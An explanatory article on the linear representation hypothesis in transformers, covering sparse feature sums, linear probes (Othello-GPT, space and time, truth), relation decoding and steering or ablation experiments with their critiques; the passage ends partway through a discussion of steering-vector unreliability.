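# Concepts as directions and the sparsity of active features in transformer activations: the evidence and the critiques

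## What is claimed: concepts as directions, few of them active at once

Large language models are neural networks that continue text, and their standard architecture is the transformer. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, and nobody chooses what each number should represent. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers what a trained network computes. Much of the field assumes that each concept a transformer has learned (a country, a plural noun, a sarcastic tone) corresponds to a direction in a space of many dimensions, and that only a few of a very large number of directions are active at any one word. The first half of this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Several of the field's standard tools depend on this hypothesis, which combines claims that could be true or false separately.

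### From a word to a point in space

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, which carries general information about the token regardless of its neighbours. The list then passes through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the process by following one token. In each layer, an attention component fetches information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network processes the result, and both add their output to the running list, called the residual stream. For example, if "water", "mud" and "fish" appear near "bank", the attention components add information that distinguishes a riverbank from a financial institution. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

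The activation vector x is the residual stream at one token and one layer. It is a list of d numbers, where d is typically in the thousands. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, these d numbers fix a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Projecting x onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a single number that measures how far x extends along that direction.

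In Beckmann and Queloz's example, if x has a large projection on the "furriness" direction, the model at that layer represents the input as strongly involving furriness. They caution that what the size of the projection measures depends on the concept. For loudness or redness, it may track how loud or red the thing is. But nothing can be the Golden Gate Bridge to a greater or lesser degree, so they interpret the size there as how strongly the input involves the bridge.

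### A sum with few terms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, put the assumption into an equation, which in a looser, approximate form reads:

x ≈ z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ... + zM·aM

The a's are the concept directions, one for each concept, and stay the same for every input. The z's are strengths and change from token to token. M is far larger than d, and most of the z's are zero at any one token.

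A toy case with invented numbers shows how this works. Let d be 4 and M be 6, and let the token be "Canada".

| Concept | Direction | Strength z at "Canada" | Projection of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 15 | 15 |
| noun | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| starts with C | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| food | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| colour | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| past tense | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

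The country term contributes (9, 12, 0, 0), the noun term (4, −3, 0, 0) and the initial-letter term (0, 0, 3, 4). Their sum is x = (13, 9, 3, 4). No single entry of x stands for "country". The first entry, 13, for example, is the sum of 9 from the country term and 4 from the noun term.

With six directions in four dimensions, x also doesn't determine a unique set of strengths. In the table, colour plus past tense equals food exactly, so adding 1 to the strengths of colour and past tense and subtracting 1 from food gives the same x, with six non-zero strengths instead of three. The original description uses the fewest directions, since every other way of building this x needs at least four, so sparsity lets us pick it out. Peng and colleagues rely here on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics which shows that one can recover a long list of strengths from a shorter list of numbers if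 few of the strengths are non-zero and the directions are well-behaved.

In the last column of the table, x projects on the food direction with a value of 3, even though "Canada" has nothing to do with food, because that direction overlaps with "starts with C". A different vector, (0, 0, 1, −0.75), reads food better because its product with the food direction is 1 and its product with x is 0. So the direction along which a model writes a concept need not be the best vector for reading it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build their analysis on this difference. They call it linear representation when x is a weighted sum of directions, and linear accessibility when multiplying x by a second set of vectors recovers the strengths. They show that linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022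 paper gave the hypothesis its current form, had treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea predates the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a small recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If so, one vector leads from male words to female words, and adding it to "king" should give a vector close to "queen". Researchers turned this into a test with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They took the vector for b, subtracted the vector for a, added the vector for c, and picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result.

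Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the accuracy of GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, fell from 75% on analogy tests of this kind to below 30% on BATS, a larger analogy benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. The drop does not refute the king-and-queen result, but it suggests that gender was a favourable case and that success on one relation between words does not reliably predict success on another.

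An analogy is also a much weaker condition than the sparse sum. It requires only that certain differences between vectors match, while the equation above requires the whole vector to break down into named parts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accordingly treats the two as different but related formulations of the hypothesis.

The wording now in general use comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, most of them at Anthropic), which describes networks as having "features of the input represented as directions in activation space". The paper splits this claim into two properties. Decomposability means that the activations can be described in terms of features that make sense independently. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that several features together produce the weighted sum of their directions. Only the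 step from features to activation vector is linear, so the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text.

Elhage and colleagues expected this arrangement partly because of empirical evidence, including the word analogies, and partly because it is convenient for the network. Most of the computation in a neural network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, but would need several steps otherwise. These arguments make linear representations likely but don't show that every concept has one. Elhage and colleagues also deliberately did not settle on a firm definition of "feature". They considered defining it as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. In the end they used properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, a definition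 they admitted was slightly circular.

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and counted two from 2022 and 447 from 2025.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and found that it combined two separate ideas. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single line through the space. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they follow rules of addition and scaling. The vector for two features together is the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature is a longer copy of the same vector. Olah considers these rules the deeper idea. If some features need several dimensions, as the days of the week seem to when a model arranges them in a circle, most interpretability work can continue with small changes, but if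 addition and scaling fail, basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights are open again.

Two years later, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still finds no consensus on the right formulation, and gives an example that fits the scaling rule poorly. Suppose a model stores the cosine of an angle as a position along a direction. Doubling the vector then produces a different cosine, possibly one outside the range from −1 to 1, whereas under the rule it should produce the same cosine with a stronger effect on later layers.

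### All features, or some

Neither version specifies how much of a model the hypothesis covers. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two readings. In the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions; in the strong reading, all or the vast majority do. Smith thought the weak reading was well supported and the strong one speculative, because confirming more directions reveals little about what researchers have not found.

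His main reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without holding an explicit record of it. A chess player, human or machine, presumably has some internal picture of the board. But if the player had to consult that picture to choose a move, it would still have to choose a move on the picture. Adding another picture would only postpone the problem, so at some point the system must act without consulting one. The rule for how a knight moves may then exist only in how the system's circuits behave, with no direction representing it.

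Smith's strongest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future positions. If it prefers one move to another because of the result of a very deep search, the decision is located somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may not be. Smith grants that most current language models contain no explicit search of this kind, so the example shows that knowledge without a direction is possible, but not how much of it a transformer has.

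He also distinguishes the strong hypothesis from monosemanticity, which is often assumed alongside it. Monosemanticity means that each direction has one meaning that a person could understand. A network might devote a direction to a counter in some internal procedure. That would fit the strong hypothesis, but nobody could explain the direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. He also qualified his support for the weak hypothesis. He explained that he had meant the fairly uncontroversial claim that one can often find a network representing something with a direction, and he conceded that going from there to the weak hypothesis as he had phrased it was a bit of a leap.

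### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues start from the same weakness. They consider the strong hypothesis testable and cite counterexamples such as the days of the week, which are represented in a circle. (Their paraphrase omits Smith's "vast majority"; a handful of exceptions would not refute his original wording.) They argue that the weak hypothesis cannot be falsified, because whenever a feature turns out to be non-linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some" features the hypothesis covers.

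Positive results also generalize poorly. One study of gender tests whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Both call the feature "gender", but evidence for a direction in one case is not evidence for a direction in the other. Nor does a result for one language model establish the same result for another, which may have different training data or a different architecture. On a strict reading, the first solid example confirmed the weak hypothesis permanently, which shows how little the hypothesis rules out.

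The survey's remedy is for researchers to fix the model, layer, feature and dataset before any test, and then to state which of two claims they are making.

The claim that a model forms a linear representation of a feature from text holds if some linear function of the activation vector recovers the feature on a given dataset with an average error no greater than a stated tolerance. If a representation passes this test, the researcher can then test whether the model uses it to produce its output. The researcher makes a specified change to the representation and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

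A formation claim might be that a linear classifier applied to the activations after layer 12 of a named model can tell country names, such as "Canada", from other words in a given set of news sentences with an error rate of at most 2%. A use claim might be that removing the country component from the vector for "Canada" makes the model stop treating Canada as a country. The formation claim can be true even if the use claim is false, because the vector may contain information that no later layer uses.

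Both statements are an improvement because evidence could show them to be false. But each result applies only to the model, layer and dataset tested, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet explain why a feature is linear for some combinations of these and not for others. Researchers also need to set the tolerance in advance. Otherwise they could declare any error rate good enough, and the statements would again be impossible to refute.

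The remedy has a narrower reach than the equation, too. It examines one feature at a time, so it is silent on how many directions share the space, how many are active together, and whether the full list is unique. The assumption as interpretability researchers use it contains five claims:

1. Concepts are readable. A linear function of the activation vector recovers the concept, for a given model, layer and dataset, within a stated error.
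2. The model uses what one can read. Changing the vector along the concept direction changes the output as a change in the concept itself should.
3. Many directions share one space. M is much larger than d, which forces the directions to overlap. This is superposition.
4. Few directions are occupied at a time. At any one token nearly all the strengths are zero.
5. There is one correct list. The directions belong to the model, and do not depend on the method or dataset with which someone looks for them.

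The strongest claim is that there is one correct list of directions, and Peng and colleagues prove a version of it under idealised conditions. Suppose the equation holds exactly for a well-behaved list of directions, with at most K non-zero strengths per input, and the inputs vary those strengths independently in every combination. Then no other well-behaved list can describe every input using fewer than K directions for each, and a list with fewer directions in total must use at least 2K of them for some input.

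Smith's essay shows why the condition about inputs matters with an example. A model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds activation vectors from a few of them, may learn nine entries if it has room, one for each coloured shape. If colour and shape always appear together and at fixed strengths, the nine entries rebuild every activation vector perfectly, using one entry per input instead of the two needed with the model's own six directions. The inputs then fail the condition, and choosing the shorter description wrongly favours the nine entries over the model's six.

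## Reading concepts from activations with linear probes

Readability is the easiest of the five claims to test. A researcher collects texts, labels each one for the concept, runs them through the model and records the activation vector x at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a linear function, called a linear probe, to predict the label from x, without changing the model's weights.

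### How to build a probe

For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, w is a list of d weights and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. For a concept with a numerical value, such as a year, the prediction is w·x + b itself, and ridge regression finds the w and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus a multiple of the squared length of w. R² measures how accurate the predictions are, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

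A simpler method needs no fitting. Take the mean activation vector μ₁ of the positive examples and the mean μ₀ of the negative ones, and set

w = μ₁ − μ₀

A new vector counts as positive if its projection on w lies above the midpoint between the two means.

Because w has thousands of entries, either kind of probe can match its training examples by chance. The meaningful score is therefore the one on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the probe.

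The two methods can give different vectors even when both classify perfectly. In the toy case of "Canada", the direction for food is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the direction for "starts with C" is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose each has strength 5 when present. If half of the food words and half of the other words start with C, the initial letter cancels out of the difference of means, leaving (0, 0, 5, 0), which lies along the direction the model uses to write food. Logistic regression with a very light penalty tilts towards (0, 0, 1, −0.75), the vector that reads food without interference from the initial letter. But if every food word in the dataset starts with C and no other word does, the difference of means is (0, 0, 8, 4), a mixture of both directions. The probe may then score perfectly on held-out words from the same dataset but fail on "bread".

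### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known dispute about linear probes concerns a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million random but legal games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "A4", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game that began with it was left out of training, the resulting model still had an error rate of 0.02%.

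To test whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for probes on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe stayed above 25% on the untrained network, so it was not computing the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model did represent the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

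Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that the probe was combining simpler, linear features. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse colours on even moves. The model predicts both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda then worked with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, to label each disc by its owner instead of its colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports the results on 1,000 held-out games.

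| Probe | Labels for each square | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%, roughly the same as the 75% reported for colours. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model and found almost the same gap, with about 75% for colours and up to 99.5% for owners. The individual accuracies vary more between papers than the gap does. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached almost 80% on colours, and linear probes on an untrained network score above 70% in their paper but only about 35% in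 Nanda and colleagues' paper.

A linear probe fails on colour because colour is the product of two variables. Let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then s × m.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | s | m | Colour s × m |
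|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the activation vector contains s and m along two directions, a linear probe can compute only a sum of the form u·s + v·m + b. This sum must be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle rows. The sums for the first and last rows add up to 2b, and so do those for the middle rows, so b would have to be both positive and negative, and no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probe did this. As a check, he trained a linear probe on colours using only the odd moves or only the even ones, which fixes s, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once he reversed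 its output.

There is a good case that the new labels are a real success for the linear representation hypothesis, rather than a change to the feature to make the hypothesis fit. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg had expected a non-linear one. The new labels also fit evidence that doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy, since Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

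Still, the activation vector contains colour, and no linear probe at any layer can read it well. If a "feature" is any property that we can recover from the vector, colour is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. To exclude it, we would have to define a feature as a property that the model itself represents, and we would then need a way to decide which properties qualify without checking whether they are linear. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a hypothetical physics model that has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. We could describe the neuron as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. The choice is unusually clear in Othello, because the rules are the same for both players and depend on ownership, but most concepts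 in ordinary text have no such rules.

### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, rather than a toy model. They assembled six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 names and their coordinates or dates. They recorded the activation vector at each name's last token and used ridge regression to predict the coordinates or dates from these vectors. They also fitted non-linear probes with 256 hidden neurons to see whether these recovered more. The table gives R² on held-out names for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, at 60% of its depth.

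| Dataset | Target | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

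Gurnee and Tegmark take the small differences between linear and non-linear probes as strong evidence that place and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly decodable. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A non-linear probe can approximate a linear one, so when it scores lower, as it does for New York, the likely cause is overfitting rather than a lack of non-linear information. And for places in the world, the non-linear probe did slightly better in all three sizes of Llama-2.

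They raise a more serious alternative explanation themselves. Suppose the model does not represent latitude but has a separate direction for membership of each country. A probe could then multiply each membership by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results. It would place every town near the middle of its country and score well, even though its information about latitude came entirely from the training labels.

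To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and applied it to the missing country. They measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5 and lower is better. In the largest model, leaving out the target's country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a century barely changed the error for historical figures (0.115 to 0.119), while leaving out a borough raised the error for New York from 0.262 to 0.433, close to random guessing. The probe typically placed missing countries in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, but concede that a hierarchy of membership features that doesn't follow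 national borders could produce the same pattern.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), a more recent analysis of the same data, suggests that the choice between coordinates and memberships is partly a false one. Its method searches smooth functions of the date or location for the one that a linear function of x predicts best, then the next best, and so on, rather than fixing the probe's target in advance. It then estimates the direction along which the model writes each function, assuming that the rest of the text's meaning varies independently of the date or location.

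In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the most readable function of time was almost exactly the year, which agrees with the earlier result. Many other functions were also readable. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, five functions of time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the 32 functions of location each singled out a US state. The decades were only moderately readable, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For location, the best function Modell found was more readable than latitude or longitude.

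A good latitude probe shows that latitude can be computed linearly from the vector, but not that the model keeps latitude as one of its own variables. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the model instead represents a place as a combination of reference points at several scales, from which both a probe and the model can compute a position.

How well a probe can read a concept also depends on the surrounding text. Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made little difference to the probes' scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably. Probe results for bare names may therefore not hold for names in other contexts.

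### True and false statements

Truth is harder to probe for than geography, because no particular words mark a sentence as true. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of short, unambiguous true and false statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means. They ran these through Llama models and trained probes on the activation vectors, including probes built from the difference between the mean vectors for true and false statements. In the larger models, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups, and a probe trained on one subject often worked on another.

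Probes transferred less reliably to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second property may correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. This property could plausibly be the association between words. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not in France" as in the true sentence "Paris is in France". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can learn this association instead of truth, score very well on such sentences and then fail on negated ones. Training on statements together with their opposites removes the correlation, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved transfer.

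Later studies disagree about how well truth probes generalize. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, report that probes trained on simple declarative statements carry over to logical transformations of them and to question answering. However, they did not find a consistent truth direction in every model, and the more capable models did better, especially on negation. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had much more negative results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The classifiers failed to transfer between tasks, and the weight vectors for different tasks had little in common.

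These studies measure slightly different things. Some probe for whether a given sentence is true, and others for whether the model has just answered correctly, which also depends on how hard the problem was and where the model tends to make mistakes. I expect signs of difficulty to look different in arithmetic than in trivia.

 

The experiments so far support a truth direction only for a given model, layer and kind of statement, which is how Lee and colleagues recommend stating the claim. Their survey cites a 2025 study of truthfulness, hallucination, refusal and other concepts in a 28-layer model, in which probes worked best at the fifteenth layer.

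### Relations between words

All the probes so far read a property of one thing. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a relation between two things is linear too. When a model completes "The capital of France is", it has to get from France to Paris, and it could do so through many layers of non-linear computation. They tested whether one matrix W and one vector b can replace that computation:

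o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the activation vector of the subject (France) at a middle layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object (Paris). They estimated W and b from the model's derivatives on a handful of examples, then checked whether the formula gave the same answers as the model for other countries. They also used the map in reverse to alter a subject's representation and see whether the model's answer changed. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes this test.

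Lee and colleagues found that the formula works well for some relations, such as country and capital, but not for others, such as company and chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. So a model can learn a fact without a linear map from subject to object. "Linear" has a broader meaning here than in the hypothesis about directions. W can rotate and stretch the whole space, whereas the word-analogy version of the hypothesis would add the same vector to every country.

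Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined whether training data could explain why some relations have linear maps and others don't. They counted how often the subject and object of each relation occurred together in the public training data of GPT-J and OLMo-7B. Linear maps formed consistently once the pairs had co-occurred on average about 1,000 times in OLMo's data and about 2,000 times in GPT-J's, regardless of when in training this happened. Some relations below these thresholds also had linear maps, so high frequency is not strictly necessary.

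This is one of the few results that predict where linearity will appear instead of adding another example of it, but it is still a correlation. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether frequency causes the linear structure or is the only factor. Frequently mentioned relations may also be simpler, with one stable answer for each subject, whereas a company's chief executive changes over time.

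### What a high score leaves open

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task from its labels rather than found the answer in the activation vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose that a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. The model cannot have represented these labels, since they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

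selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of 2 points, so we learn little about the model from its 97%. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is far more informative. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older recurrent language model, and found that non-linear probes were often much less selective than linear ones with similar accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, whether or not one accepts the hypothesis.

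Selectivity detects memorised words because the same words appear in training and testing. It is less useful for Gurnee and Tegmark's data, where nearly every name occurs once, so a probe that memorised random coordinates for the training names could not predict those of the held-out names. Selectivity also doesn't detect a linear probe that assembles its answer from simpler features, as in the country membership example. Detecting this requires holding out whole countries or kinds of statement from training, and each such test rules out only the shortcuts its designer thought of.

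The untrained network is a different control, and a strong one in Othello. It shows that the probe can't compute the board from the traces of the moves that survive in random activations. But it doesn't show whether the trained model computed the board or the probe computed it from the model's useful intermediate results. The colour labels are an example, because the non-linear probe passed the control but was probably still doing the final multiplication itself.

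Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT and found a clear case of a model forming a representation without using it. A linear probe could recover most of the board from a one-layer model, whose top predicted moves were legal about 95% of the time. But when they edited the activation vector so that the probe decoded a different board, the model's predictions did not change to match. The predictions of a four-layer model did respond to such edits. In an eight-layer model, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe's accuracy was nearly at its highest.

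Another reason for caution comes from Nanda and colleagues, who compared the layer at which their probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the model's predicted moves were first all correct. In the second half of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer, so in those positions the model must have had some way to find legal moves without a fully correct board. A cruder rule may be enough when few squares are left and most of them are legal.

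Gurnee and Tegmark offer a partial reply for place and time. They searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that tracked location or date across cities, landmarks, songs and books. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, so their weights are evidence that the network itself reads or writes along roughly that direction. Measuring how much the model's output depends on the direction requires intervening on the activation vector.

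## Whether the model uses a direction: steering, ablation and swapping

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept direction v by changing the activation vector x along v at one layer while the model runs, then checking whether the output changes accordingly. They change x in three ways: steering, ablation and swapping. In the formulas below, v has length one, α is a number the researcher chooses, and x_s is the activation vector from a second input, called the source.

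| Intervention | New activation vector | Projection on v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | x + αv | v·x + α |
| Ablation | x − (v·x)v | 0 |
| Interchange (swapping) | x + (v·x_s − v·x)v | v·x_s |

None of them changes anything perpendicular to v.

If steering works, the later layers respond to v, but the model may not rely on v when nobody interferes, because a large α can create vectors that no text would produce. Ablation tests whether the model relies on v. If the model can no longer do a task after ablation, it had been using something along v, though not necessarily the concept in question. In the toy case, "Canada" has the activation vector (13, 9, 3, 4), and removing the food direction (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (13, 9, 0, 4). Food had a strength of zero, yet the projection on "starts with C" falls from 5 to 3.2 because the two directions overlap. An experimenter might wrongly conclude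 that the model uses the food concept to spell.

Swapping tests the most specific prediction. Suppose the model reads a hostile film review and the inserted value comes from an enthusiastic one. If v carries sentiment, the model should continue the hostile review as if it were enthusiastic, but still about the same film. The model also produces the inserted value on real text, although its combination with the rest of x may be unusual.

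### Searching for the direction to swap

The vector v can come from a probe or a difference of means. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns v from the results of the swaps. The researcher first writes down a small algorithm that the model might be following, with a named variable such as "sentiment of the review". For many pairs of inputs, the researcher uses the algorithm to compute the answer expected when this variable takes its value from the source. Starting from a random v, gradient descent then adjusts v so that the model's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

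A variable may need k dimensions instead of one. The formula then becomes

x' = x + VVᵀ(x_s − x)

where the k columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

### From sentiment to 512 concepts

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. They tested it on template sentences and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. When they ablated the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying the reviews. For example, a model that started at 90% accuracy on a balanced two-way task would fall to about 60%.

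Ablating the direction only at commas accounted for 36 points of the 76-point loss, nearly half. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have collected sentiment from earlier words and stored it there for later use. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, and a probe applied only to emotional words would have missed the sentiment stored at commas. But sentiment is a favourable case because it is common in text and has two clear opposites.

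In a study published in *Science* in February 2026, Beaglehole and colleagues tried a much larger range of concepts, 512 in five classes that include fears, moods and places. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were more steerable, and the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi.

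The method in *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) first trains a non-linear predictor at each layer to recognise the concept from x. At every training example, it then computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to x would raise the prediction fastest. It averages the products ggᵀ and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, which is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive overall. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of each layer's vector at every token. The intervention is therefore a fixed vector for each layer, even though the predictor is non-linear.

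The number of the 512 concepts that can be steered depends heavily on details of the procedure. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same concepts and evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to comment on 400 general statements, half of them preceded by an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. They varied the token from which they took the activation vectors. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, including one that opens the header of the assistant's turn and one that closes it. The table gives the share of concepts successfully steered.

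| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen separately for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Lovers of a particular place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Beaglehole and colleagues had used the closing marker. For the last column, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, and steered only the layers where this attention was significantly high. These last two changes raised the total to about 95%.

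These results weaken any argument based on a failure to steer. Someone who had tried only the closing marker would have failed to steer nine out of ten fears, although most of them have a vector that works. The successes support the weak hypothesis for many more concepts than before, but they give less direct support to the claim that the model uses these directions. The vectors come from instructions to play a character, so a "fear of marriage" vector may partly carry the instruction to play someone as well as the fear. The success rate also doesn't measure how well the model performs after ablation, which is the evidence that made the sentiment result persuasive.

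### How often steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector can raise the average score for a behaviour while lowering it on many individual inputs. Braun measured how often this happens on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted in February 2026). One set tests for short-sightedness with a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week.

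For each of 250 training questions, Braun appended the short-sighted answer, then the patient one, and recorded the activation vector at the answer token in the thirteenth layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. The difference between the two vectors for question i is Δ_i, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Braun then added s while the model answered 500 new questions, and calculated

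m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

where the scores are those the model gives to possible next tokens. Steering pushed the wrong way if m fell.

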